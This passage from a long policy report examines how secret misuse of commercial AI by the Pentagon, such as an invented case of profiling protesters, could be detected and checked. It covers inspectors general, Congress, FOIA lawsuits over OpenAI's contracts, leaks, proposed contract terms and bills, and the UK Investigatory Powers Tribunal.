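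Gabbard denied hiding anything and said the IG had to keep the complaint in a safe because the employee had written highly sensitive information into it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*. The employee's lawyers answered that the original form was one page with no such information, and that investigators had asked for the rest. Gabbard also told the IG that her acting general counsel had never informed her that the instructions were outstanding.

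The complaint may have been weak, and she had some support on the substance. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called it an effort to undermine the president, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. Christopher Fox, who replaced Johnson as IG, wrote that he respected the earlier decision but would not have classed the complaint as an urgent concern.

That does not excuse the delay, because the law lets an employee go to Congress even when the IG finds a complaint not credible. But as Gabbard's lawyers noted, the law sets no deadline for the director's instructions, so a director can stall a complaint by doing nothing. When the employee's lawyer offered to brief lawmakers anyway, Gabbard's general counsel warned of possible criminal charges if classified details came out, according to Newsday.

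The eight leaders did not see everything either. They asked for the intelligence report behind the complaint, but Gabbard's office cited executive privilege and refused to give them an unredacted copy. Warner and Representative Jim Himes called this refusal unprecedented in a letter of 24 February (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), and the employee still had no instructions at that point.

### What Congress hears

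The president must by law keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" about intelligence activities and promptly report illegal ones. For the most sensitive covert actions, the president may tell only eight congressional leaders. The armed services committees oversee other military activities and receive notices about certain operations. Which committee hears about the profiles, if any, could therefore depend on whether the command calls them intelligence or base security. Officials who believe the work is lawful also won't report it as a violation.

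Congress is more likely to hear about a change in written policy. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09, which OpenAI's weapons term relies on. The Pentagon also formally told lawmakers in March 2026 that it considered Anthropic a supply chain risk. Lawmakers would get no comparable notice when a lawyer at one command decides that a search is legal.

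Asking the Pentagon directly has not worked well so far. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, opened an inquiry into the OpenAI contract on 23 March (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Opens Investigation into Pentagon’s Designation of Anthropic As National Security Risk*, 2026). In July Warren (2026) asked for the full terms of all eight companies' agreements. She also asked whether the Pentagon uses AI to analyse bulk data about Americans, including purchased location records, or to pick Americans for surveillance. Full answers would expose the analyst's work, but a single senator cannot compel them. A committee can issue a subpoena, but this normally needs the support of the majority party, which in 2026 was the president's party.

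In October 2025, Hegseth also ordered most Pentagon staff to get approval from the department's legislative office before dealing with Congress in their official roles. Whistleblowers keep their legal rights, but the order makes it harder for committee staff to learn of problems through ordinary conversations.

### What members may say

A member who learns about the profiles in a secret briefing cannot reveal them without authorisation. Both chambers forbid it, and a member who breaks the rule can lose a committee seat or face expulsion. The Constitution does protect members from prosecution for what they say in congressional proceedings. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing.

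Congress has an approved way to publish classified information. An intelligence committee can vote to release it, the president has five days to object, and the full chamber can then override the objection. The House committee used this procedure in 2018 to release a memo about FBI surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, with the support of the majority and the president. A minority member worried about a program the president wants to keep secret does not have that support.

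Members of Congress usually resort to hints when they talk publicly about classified programs. In 2011 Senator Wyden told the Senate that when Americans learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry." He was referring to the phone records program but could not describe it.

### Are these the right bodies to do it?

Defenders of this system argue that secret programs need overseers with access to classified information. A judge hears one plaintiff's case and may have to dismiss it to protect a source. An inspector general can compare hundreds of files, as the Justice Department's did with the FBI's letters, and Congress can change the law or cut off funding for every command at once. Voters can also remove members of Congress. The NSA's inspector general reported no interference by the agency between October 2024 and March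 2025, which suggests that this access can work in practice.

This is a good argument for giving IGs and committees the first look, but a weaker one for keeping courts out, because it depends on the overseers seeing everything. The NSA's IG was unaware of the Bush program for its first ten months. Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the few lawmakers the administration briefed, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney in July 2003 that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" what he had heard, because he could not consult his staff or a lawyer.

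AI also makes oversight harder in practice because misuse can be part of one analyst's routine work, as with the protesters' profiles, done with a tool that the Pentagon has urged everyone to use. Rockefeller at least knew that a program existed, but no official would think to brief a senator about these profiles. An IG might still find them by sampling the platform's logs, as investigators sampled the FBI's files, and could persuade the command to delete them. If the IG's report were classified, OpenAI would continue supplying the model without knowing that anyone had broken its terms.

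## How has secret misuse come to light before?

If an inspector general's report on the protesters' profiles stayed classified, the protesters and OpenAI would have to learn about the profiles some other way. Since 1970, Americans have learned of many secret surveillance programs, mostly through leaks, reporters and official releases. Those cases give a rough idea of how long discovery takes.

### Nine disclosures

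| What the government did | Began | Public learned | How | Lag in years | Did a court rule on its legality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA and its predecessors copied international telegrams (Project SHAMROCK) | 1945 | 1975 | News reports and the Church Committee | 30 | No, secrecy ended the lawsuit |
| The CIA opened Americans' letters | 1953 | 1974 | Leak to The New York Times, then the Church Committee | 21 | Yes, unlawful (1978) |
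| The FBI disrupted political groups (COINTELPRO) | 1956 | 1971 | Burglars stole FBI files | 15 | Yes, unlawful in one party's case (1986) |
| The Army kept files on protesters | 1967 | 1970 | A former officer's magazine article | 3 | No, the activists lacked standing |
| The NSA collected phone records in bulk | 2001 | 2013 | Edward Snowden's leak | 12 | Yes, unlawful (2015) |
| The NSA wiretapped international calls without warrants | 2001 | 2005 | Leak to The New York Times | 4 | Yes, unlawful (2006 and 2010), but appeals courts overturned both rulings |
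| The Pentagon kept reports on anti-war protests (TALON) | 2003 | 2005 | NBC News obtained an internal list | 2 | No |
| The NSA checked phone records against unapproved numbers | 2006 | 2013 | Official release during lawsuits | 7 | Yes, the FISC in secret (2009) |
| The FBI searched Section 702 data for protesters and campaign donors | 2020 | 2023 | Official release of a FISC opinion | 3 | The FISC discussed the violations in secret (2022) |

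The Church Committee, a Senate panel under Frank Church, investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. The Senate set it up after Seymour Hersh reported in The New York Times that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. The committee found that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters. In the last years of the NSA's SHAMROCK program, analysts went through about 150,000 telegrams a month.

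COINTELPRO came to light through two disclosures. In March 1971, burglars broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed what they found to newspapers. One page included the word "COINTELPRO" with no explanation. NBC reporter Carl Stern found out what it meant by suing under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a 1966 law that lets anyone request federal records.

TALON is the closest match to the invented example. It gathered reports of possible threats to military bases and personnel. NBC's list covered about 1,500 incidents and included dozens of anti-war meetings and protests, one of them at a Quaker meeting house in Florida. The Pentagon admitted it had kept reports it should have deleted, and closed the program in 2007.

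In at least five of the nine cases, the public learned of the misuse because someone took records or passed on information without permission. Leaks also contributed to the official releases. The ACLU sued in 2011 for records of how the government interpreted Section 215 of the Patriot Act. It received the FISC's opinions on the phone records program in September 2013, three months after Snowden's leak, and the government gave the same papers to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, according to the ACLU (2013).

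The median lag is seven years. A company generally has six years to bring a contract claim against the government, so under the ordinary rule a vendor in five of these cases would have learned of a breach too late to sue. The six years can start later if the government concealed the facts, but OpenAI would have to persuade a judge that the government had done so.

Only three of the nine cases produced a public ruling of illegality that stood. One concerned the CIA's mail-opening program. Three Americans asked the agency for their files, received copies of their own opened letters, sued, and won $1,000 each.

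### What the list leaves out

The table can include only misuse that someone has discovered. If the public finds out about one secret abuse in five, the other four are missing from the table. These cases therefore don't show that secret programs always come out in the end.

For a related reason, the short lags in recent cases do not show that the government now gets caught faster. A misuse that began in 2020 can appear in the table only if someone exposed it by 2026, so any that will surface later are missing.

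The list also over-represents large programs, because more people know about them. As an invented example, if each person who knows of a misuse has an independent 1% chance of exposing it each year, exposure within a year is almost certain when 500 people know. Perhaps four people know about the protesters' profiles: the analyst, the supervisor, the lawyer and an administrator at the prime contractor. The chance of exposure would then be about 4% in the first year and 25% over seven years. Real people do not act independently, and one who is appalled may be more likely to expose a misuse than a hundred who are indifferent. Still, the Army needed agents at meetings and staff at Fort Holabird to build its files, while the analyst needed only purchased data and a model. AI may make this kind of misuse harder to discover because fewer people have to take part.

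The list also omits problems that agencies found and fixed themselves, and a program can be secret and still be lawful. Outsiders cannot count those cases either.

### The lawsuit over the AI contracts

In the newest test of what the public can learn, The Intercept and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed a FOIA lawsuit. OpenAI had not responded when The Intercept (2026) asked it for specific contract language in March, so the lawsuit sought the government's copies.

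The Pentagon released more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, covering the four companies' July 2025 prototype agreements and later amendments. The readable parts contain many details about cooperation, including the companies' agreement to join the Pentagon in simulated crises and to forecast the risks of their own future models. The Intercept reported that the government, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, blacked out descriptions of the products it added later.

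OpenAI's 27 February amendment has a "System Oversight" section that might show whether OpenAI's staff can read a flagged request or learn what happened to it, but the section is completely blacked out. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, though the Pentagon had not yet produced those companies' agreements for classified networks.

Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because a description of what OpenAI's classifiers look for would help a disloyal insider avoid them. It is harder to see how a spy would benefit from knowing whether OpenAI has any right to review flagged requests, which is what an outsider would most need to know to judge the company's promise of independent verification.

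OpenAI's agreement for classified networks is probably an other transaction agreement (OT). HigherGov, a website that republishes procurement records, lists the company's 2025 prototype deal as an OT, and the February document appears to amend that deal. If the agreement is an OT, its remedies depend mostly on terms that outsiders have not seen.

Procurement records reveal little. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency* reports that other transaction agreements (OTs) do not appear on USASpending, the government's main public spending site, and that the other main database has required users to log in since February. The Cyber Command contract, worth $3.5 million, was active when OpenAI announced on 2 March that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services. Cyber Command is a military command, so the contract does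 not contradict the announcement, but a reader of the announcement would not have guessed that the contract existed. Its entry on HigherGov describes the work only as "AI platform training".

### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

One document in the release calls for "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models built for national security work that have "minimal refusal rates". The dispute over whether OpenAI agreed to that wording shows how hard it is to establish even a contract's terms.

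The clause appears in contract version P00003. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed documents, and nothing it received was labeled a draft. When it asked whether this was the final agreement, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said it was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that answer. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" and promised a full account, then stopped replying. Days later, The Intercept recounts, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

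OpenAI says that it rejected the clause in a draft and "has never agreed" to such language. This is plausible, because drafts circulate in any negotiation and OpenAI would be taking a large risk by denying a clause that a court might soon make public. The denial also fits the company's February announcement that it was not supplying "guardrails off" models. But a separate paper that both parties signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003. The Pentagon's denial is narrower than OpenAI's. It covers only "any active" contract, so it would be true even if an earlier version had included the phrase. The final text of P00003 would settle whether OpenAI agreed to the clause.

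By early December 2026, The Intercept did not appear to have published that document or the other companies' classified-network agreements. In November, it filed two more FOIA lawsuits against the Pentagon, over casualties in the Iran war and a list of disfavoured journalists. The Pentagon had produced nothing in response to the FOIA requests that led to those lawsuits, according to Valdez (2026), in *The Intercept Sues U.S. Military Over Iran Casualty Tally*.

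### What the Pentagon may withhold

FOIA has nine exemptions. Four of them matter most here.

| Exemption | What it covers | What it could hide in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified information | The profiles and the analyst's prompts |
| 3 | Information that another statute protects | Anything about the NSA's activities, if it took part |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information | Prices, and how OpenAI's classifiers work |
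| 5 | Internal deliberations and legal advice | The command lawyer's opinion |

Judges may read the disputed records in private and can reject the agency's decision, but they usually defer to the agency on classified material. In March 2019, the journalist Nick Turse requested the military's review of possible civilian casualties from a drone strike in Somalia, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion*. Almost six years later, the judge presumed that officials had acted in good faith when they predicted that disclosure would cause harm, and declined to look at the withheld information, according to the Department of Justice's summary of the ruling (2025).

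Courts sometimes reject the government's reasons for withholding records. Sam Biddle, a reporter at The Intercept, requested records of how a Pentagon AI team had used Google's technology in 2017 and early 2018. The Pentagon found about 5,000 pages and withheld them all, arguing that they would reveal weaknesses in "critical infrastructure", including its approach to developing AI. In a *Memorandum Order* of September 2024, Judge Timothy Kelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found this explanation inadequate, noting that an approach "is not usually considered 'infrastructure'". But he did not order the records released, and he let the Pentagon try again under any exemption. The government can succeed on a second attempt, as it did in April 2026 in a case about proposed export restrictions, after giving the court a fuller explanation, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court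 opinions* (2026).

Under Exemption 4, a vendor can influence what the government withholds. Many courts used to require proof that disclosure would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in 2019, so information can now qualify if the company normally keeps it private and gave it to the government on the understanding that it would stay private. Agencies generally ask a company before releasing its confidential information, so OpenAI could say that it did not object to the release of its contract. That would weaken the commercial grounds for redacting the contract but would not affect anything the Pentagon had classified.

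Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act can protect the government's legal reasoning from disclosure. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit let the Justice Department withhold an opinion from its Office of Legal Counsel about how the FBI could obtain phone records. The court held that the FBI had not adopted the opinion as its own policy. The public knew about the opinion only because an inspector general had mentioned it.

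Delay can keep records from the public as effectively as an exemption. The law normally gives agencies 20 working days to answer a request, but the Department of War reported that its backlog had grown from 21,436 requests to 30,476. The ACLU (2024) noted that the Pentagon and NSA inspectors general had finished a joint report on the NSA's use of AI in October 2022 but had still not released even a declassified version. The ACLU sued for the NSA's studies of AI in April 2024, and the parties were still working through requests about military and NSA use of AI in June 2025, according to Mealey's *Parties* (2025). The Air Force Research Laboratory did answer 404 Media's request about a generative AI contract, but it sent many pages that were completely blacked out.

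Agencies whose work is not classified have fewer grounds for refusing to disclose information about their AI. In October 2026, a judge ruled partly against the Internal Revenue Service, which wanted to withhold "data cards" describing its AI models, according to the Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview*.

### Neither confirm nor deny

The schoolteacher who suspects that the command has a file on her could request it, but the Pentagon would probably refuse to confirm or deny that it exists. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. When a journalist asked for records of the agency's efforts to keep the story out of the press, the CIA would not say whether it had any.

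The reasoning is similar to Justice Alito's in *Clapper*. If the Pentagon told people without files that they had none, anyone who got a different answer would know that they had one. To protect the secret, it has to give everyone the same refusal. This makes sense for a suspected bomber, but when the files cover several thousand people at a protest, it lets the command hide the existence of the whole collection by refusing to discuss any one record.

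An agency can lose the right to give this answer if officials discuss the subject in public. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit held that the CIA could not refuse to say whether it had records about drone strikes, because senior officials had already discussed the strikes publicly. The CIA then had to acknowledge that it had records, but it could still argue for withholding their contents. For the same reason, an official statement that the command analyses protests would help the teacher much more than a newspaper report would.

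One recent lawsuit is about AI use rather than contract terms. The Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026) describes a request by The War Horse for records of how Hegseth and other senior officials use generative AI. The request is mainly about whether these officials have typed secrets into commercial tools. Even a complete answer would not show how an analyst at a command uses AI.

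### What a leaker would risk

The people most able to expose the profiles also have the most to lose. Three of the best-known leakers of recent years worked for contractors, as OpenAI's engineer does. Snowden has lived in Russia since 2013 and faces Espionage Act charges if he returns. Reality Winner, who sent The Intercept a single NSA report on Russian election hacking, was sentenced in 2018 to five years and three months. Daniel Hale, who leaked documents about drone strikes, was sentenced in 2021 to 45 months. Courts have generally not let such defendants argue to a jury that the public needed to know.

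Prosecutors do not always charge people who disclose secret programs, or win when they do. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, admitted in 2008 that he had told The New York Times about the warrantless wiretapping. The FBI had searched his home, but the government never charged him. Thomas Drake of the NSA first raised concerns about a surveillance program with the Pentagon inspector general and Congress, and later spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him with ten felonies in 2010. The case collapsed, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and served no prison time. By then he had lost his career, and that risk alone would discourage most people from coming forward.

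The government has legitimate reasons to worry about leaks. A leaker decides alone what is safe to publish and may misjudge it. Snowden, for instance, also took many files about foreign intelligence that had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. An engineer who leaked the profiles would also give a reporter thousands of people's home addresses.

Cleared staff sign a nondisclosure agreement that binds them for life, and many must submit their writing for government review before publishing it, even after they leave the job. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take all the profits from a book by Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had skipped that review, even though the government did not claim that the book contained secrets. If OpenAI learned that its engineer had leaked the profiles, federal security rules would require the company to report the leak, but they do not require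 anyone to tell OpenAI's board that the Pentagon has broken the contract.

Even if a newspaper published a leaked profile, the engineer could not tell OpenAI's uncleared lawyers whether it was genuine, because publication does not declassify information.

### What each channel could reveal about the profiles

| Channel | The contract clause | The analyst's use of the model | The legal reasoning |
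|---|---|---|---|
| FOIA request | Much of it, with redactions | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| Procurement database | Only the contract's existence, value and dates | No | No |
| Leak | Yes, from someone who has the contract | The best chance | Only if the source has the lawyer's advice |
| Lawsuit between a vendor and the Pentagon | Yes, where the parties dispute it | In general terms | Whatever the government argues openly |
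| Inspector general or Congress | Yes | Yes, though perhaps only in a classified report | Yes, with the same limit |
| Official release | Yes | Possible, usually years later | Possible, usually years later |

Anthropic's lawsuit forced the government to file the documents behind the blacklisting, a record that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called "slim". Within six months, the public learned who tested Claude Gov and how little Anthropic could see, while FOIA requesters had taken much longer to get less information. But a lawsuit reveals only what the two sides need to argue their case, and neither side needed to name a military operation.

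OpenAI already has its own contract, but it lacks evidence of how the government uses its AI, which would most likely come from a leak. The government's legal reasoning would probably come out last. In August 2013, two months after Snowden's leak exposed the phone records program, the government defended the program by publishing its legal justification.

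## What would make the clauses easier to enforce?

The public usually learns of secret misuse years later, if at all, so a clause is most useful when it changes what officials do before any misuse occurs. It can sometimes do that without anyone going to court.

### What a clause can do without a court

The analyst in the invented example was not trying to break a rule, and the command's lawyer advised that the law allowed the work. If the contract had flatly banned profiles of Americans, the lawyer would also have had to check the work against that ban, which would have been easy. A clause that only requires compliance with the law gives the lawyer nothing more to check. Even a flat ban helps only if the lawyer knows about it, and the lawyer may not know, because procurement officials hold the contract and the analyst works inside another company's platform. A short notice on the login screen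 might prevent more misuse than a contract clause that nobody at the command has read.

A written term also gives staff who object a firmer basis than conscience. But the law protecting defence contractors' employees from reprisals covers reports of lawbreaking, gross waste and abuse of authority, and does not mention a simple breach of contract. If the profiles broke the contract but no law, OpenAI's engineer would probably have to report them as an abuse of authority to be protected.

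The clause can also help a company leave a contract. A board that ends an agreement over a specific broken promise can explain the decision to investors and cite the breach if the Pentagon accuses the company of default.

Publishing the terms also lets the public criticise them. Tillipman recounts that hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and that a boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and the company added the March sentences within days. Public pressure worked because anyone could read the wording, but it cannot work on a breach that no outsider knows about.

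### Changes to the contract

| Change | Obstacle it removes | What it leaves | Who would probably object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define terms such as "surveillance" and "private information" | Disputes over whether they cover purchased data | Nobody may learn of the breach | Pentagon lawyers, who want room for unforeseen missions |
| Add a use restriction against profiling Americans | The need to show that the government broke a law | The same secrecy | Pentagon leaders, whose policy is "any lawful use" |
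| Keep tamper-evident logs | Missing or altered records | Someone still has to read them | Security officials, and prime contractors that bear the cost |
| Let cleared independent auditors read the logs | The company's inability to see how the military uses its model | Auditors may miss a breach or be unable to describe it | Commanders and counterintelligence staff |
| Notify the vendor when the government reinterprets a law | Secret changes in what "lawful" means | Informal advice at a single command | Government lawyers, who want their advice kept confidential |
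| Send disputes to arbitrators with clearances | Slow courts and excluded evidence | The protesters still have no part in the case | The Pentagon and the Justice Department |

In a tamper-evident log, software computes a short fingerprint of each entry and stores it in the next one. When someone later changes an entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the stored copy. If the platform sends its latest fingerprint to an inspector general every night, the inspector general could detect changes even if an administrator rewrote the whole log.

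The log would also need to record where data came from. Palantir's Maven platform holds data from brokers alongside data from military sensors, according to Toh and Mullins, and a prompt may not show which kind the analyst used. The Pentagon might also want better records so it can monitor how well vendors' systems perform. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, question whether it can get enough data from those proprietary systems to do so.

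Auditors could not read every request. In an invented example, a platform handles a million requests a month, and the analyst makes 4,000 of them, each to profile one protester. An auditor who reads 500 requests at random has about an 87% chance of seeing at least one profile. If the analyst instead asks for 200 profiles at a time, only 20 requests contain them, and the chance falls to about 1%. Auditors would therefore have to search for requests that return information about many Americans, as well as taking random samples.

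The contract could let the auditor give OpenAI's board one of three unclassified answers: no breach found, breach found, or unable to tell. This would give the board more to act on than the word of an engineer who could not describe the evidence.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June telling the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, which OpenAI's weapons term relies on. OpenAI could read a new directive if the Pentagon published it, but it would not see a secret legal opinion about location data. A duty to tell the company's cleared lawyer the conclusion of such an opinion, but not the reasoning, would largely solve that problem. The duty would not reveal the advice in the invented example, because a lawyer at one command who reads the law generously is unlikely to call that reading a reinterpretation.

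An OT can include a custom disputes process. Federal law lets agencies accept binding arbitration if they have issued guidance on it after consulting the attorney general and the agreement caps the award. Arbitrators with clearances could read the profiles and rule within weeks. The Pentagon might still refuse to produce the file, so the contract would have to let the arbitrators assume the company's account was true if that happened. The contract could also let the arbitrators decide whether to pause a disputed use. That would be safer for the company than pausing the use on its own, given how broadly the D.C. Circuit read the word "deny".

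### Would the Pentagon agree?

A use restriction conflicts directly with Hegseth's January memo, although the March sentences show that the Pentagon will accept something close to one under pressure. Logs, auditors, notices and arbitrators make it easier to tell whether a use was lawful without forbidding any lawful use, so a department that intends to obey the law has no objection to them in principle. Its practical objection is that letting more people read a command's prompts increases the risk of espionage. The Pentagon would probably accept logs that it controls but resist letting outsiders read them.

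OpenAI has little power to insist on these terms because the Pentagon has agreements with seven other companies for its classified networks and could give the work to one of them. The terms would be more likely to last if the government put them in every vendor's contract.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, has been drafting its own standard AI clause. The first version would have let the government use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". Tillipman says it would also have stopped AI systems from refusing work because of a vendor's "discretionary policies". Contractors objected, and the GSA published a second draft on 17 June, according to the law firm alert *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026).

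The new draft pulls back from the broad licence and requires the government to give written notice and a chance to fix problems before it terminates a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). PilieroMazza notes that the clause covers only GSA contracts in which a large language model processes government data. Comments closed on 3 August, and the GSA may adopt the clause through formal rulemaking, a quicker deviation from its existing rules, or both, according to Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding* (2026). The clause would not govern the Pentagon's own agreements, but the revision suggests that vendors can change the government's standard terms when many of them object at once.

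### What Congress has proposed

| Measure | What it would do about surveillance at home | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (S. 4113), Senator Elissa Slotkin | Ban AI monitoring or profiling of people in the United States without an individual legal basis | Introduced 17 March 2026 and referred to committee |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (S. 4656), Senator Kirsten Gillibrand | Require written approval from a senior official | Introduced 2 June and referred to committee |
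| Senate defence authorisation bill (S. 4784) | Ban certain domestic surveillance with AI | The Armed Services Committee approved it on 10 June |
| House defence authorisation bill | Set up reporting of AI incidents and require a policy update that covers audits | The House passed it in July |

Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) best fits the protesters' case. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI for "monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" anyone inside the country unless it had "an individualized, articulable legal basis". The ban would apply wherever the data came from, which would settle the argument about purchased records. Because it covers "profiling", it would also apply whether or not studying stored records counts as surveillance. The command's lawyer approved work on a whole crowd, which does not seem to meet the requirement for an individualized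 basis.

A second sentence bans using AI "solely" to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects. The command could avoid that ban by saying it also wanted to protect the base. The bill also does not define a legal basis or give anyone a right to sue.

The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would have the defence secretary designate domestic surveillance as a "high-consequence" use of AI, which an under secretary of defence or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve in writing (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). A senior official would then have to sign a decision that a supervisor made in the invented example. But that official could be Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic.

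Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) says the Senate defence bill bans the same three uses as Slotkin's bill and is stronger because it drops her waiver. Dropping the waiver makes no difference to the protesters, since it covered only autonomous weapons. The committee's language on domestic surveillance matters more to them. Liang finds it less specific than the language in the other Democratic proposals, and vague wording would leave the Pentagon's lawyers room to approve the profiles.

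Section 1634 of Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would also require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon about an acute national security risk within 72 hours, and the Pentagon to notify the armed services committees within seven days. Most of the incidents it lists involve spying, theft, sabotage or a model that behaves dangerously. Congress would therefore hear about a stolen model, but probably not about profiles that a lawyer had approved. The section also doesn't require the Pentagon to report its own misuse to the company. Congress could fix that by adding suspected breaches of the surveillance ban to the list and requiring both sides to report them.

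Another bill, which MeriTalk describes, would protect personnel who report AI misuse or civil liberties violations, including through anonymous channels.

Any ban Congress passed would also strengthen existing contracts, because "all lawful purposes" would no longer include the banned use. It would also answer Michael's complaint that one private company should not write the military's rules, since elected lawmakers would write them. Slotkin told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, that the plan to include her text in the original Senate bill was evidence of bipartisan agreement. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and even the Senate committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

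The House passed its bill by only 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). A Senate vote on taking up the other version failed on 14 July, with 50 senators in favour and 46 against (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). On 22 October, McManus was still urging lawmakers to include "robust guardrails" (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026). Congress had not finished the bill in early December.

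### A right to sue

None of these measures would clearly help the schoolteacher get into court. Congress could give her a right to sue, but she would still have to show a concrete injury, because the Constitution requires one. Congress could, however, help her find out that she has been injured. When police wiretap someone in an ordinary criminal case, a judge must normally have that person notified within 90 days after the surveillance ends, but can postpone the notice. A similar rule for AI profiles would give the teacher the evidence she lacks. The Pentagon would object that notifying all 4,000 protesters might warn someone it had good reason to watch.

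She would still face the state secrets privilege. After *Fazaga*, a law that only provides for private review would not be enough, so Congress would have to say expressly that a judge may read the evidence in private and decide the case on it despite the privilege. The State Secrets Protection Act, introduced in the Senate in 2008 and again in 2009, would have made judges examine the evidence themselves, but Congress never passed it. The Justice Department would probably argue that Congress cannot take away a privilege that rests on the president's constitutional powers.

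### The British tribunal

The United Kingdom has had a court for such complaints since 2000. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears claims that intelligence agencies, the police and some other public bodies used covert surveillance unlawfully. Complaining costs nothing and does not require a lawyer or proof of surveillance. A case that raises a serious legal question usually goes as follows:

1. The tribunal assumes that the person's allegations are true and hears argument in public on whether such surveillance would be lawful.
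2. It then examines in private what the agency actually did. Agencies must hand over whatever it asks for, however secret.
3. If the complaint succeeds, the tribunal can award compensation, cancel a warrant or order the agency to destroy records.
4. If it fails, the person learns only that the tribunal made "no determination" in their favour. That can mean that nobody was watching or that the surveillance was lawful.

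The plaintiffs in *Clapper* lost because they could only guess that the government was monitoring them, and the first step avoids that problem. The last step addresses Justice Alito's concern that a terrorist could use a lawsuit to find out whether the government was listening.

The tribunal first ruled against an intelligence agency in February 2015, when it held that the rules under which Britain received communications intercepted by the NSA had been unlawful because the government had kept them too secret. In April it ordered GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to destroy confidential legal material belonging to a Libyan dissident, Sami al-Saadi. In June it found that GCHQ had broken its own procedures in handling two human rights groups' communications. One of the groups was Amnesty International, which the tribunal had misidentified as an Egyptian organisation until it corrected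 the error in July. Amnesty's American branch had lost *Clapper* two years earlier because it could not show that its communications were being intercepted.

Complaints to the tribunal rarely succeed. By the end of 2010 it had received 1,120 and upheld ten, five of them from one family whom a local council had followed to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. This rate is a poor measure of the tribunal's fairness, because many people who complain have no real reason to think anyone is watching them. In the mid-2010s the tribunal dismissed about half of complaints as frivolous or vexatious. It still rules against public bodies, and in December 2024 it awarded £4,000 each to two Northern Irish journalists, Barry McCaffrey and Trevor Birney, after police had spied on them to find a source.

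Critics object that complainants cannot see or answer the secret evidence. They also say that the February 2015 ruling was too lenient, since the tribunal held that the rules became lawful once the government described them during the case. The tribunal also depends on the agencies' honesty, because even a judge who can read every file may be misled about what the files contain. In July 2025 the High Court found that MI5, the domestic security service, had given false evidence to several courts, including the tribunal.

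European human rights law allows some people to challenge secret surveillance without evidence that it affected them. Roman Zakharov, an editor in St Petersburg, complained that Russian phone companies had to give the security service direct access to calls. Russian courts rejected his case because he could not prove that anyone had intercepted his own. In *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights asked two questions:

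- Could the surveillance law affect this person, either because they belong to a group it targets or because it covers everyone who uses the service?
- Does the country offer an effective way to complain? If not, the person need not show any particular risk. If so, they must show that their situation puts them "potentially at risk".

Zakharov won. The second question gives governments a reason to create a working tribunal, because once one exists, people have to show more before they can go to the European court. Under this test the teacher could probably challenge the rules on purchased location data, since they affect almost anyone with a phone and no American court has given her a realistic way to complain.

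US federal courts could not adopt the test without changing their reading of the Constitution. But the standing rule binds only those courts, so Congress could set up a tribunal inside the executive branch. President Joe Biden created a similar body, the Data Protection Review Court, in 2022 to satisfy European regulators. It hears complaints about US signals intelligence from people in approved foreign countries, who do not have to show that anyone collected their data. The teacher could not use it, because she is an American in the United States and her complaint is about purchased records.

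### The protesters under the strongest versions

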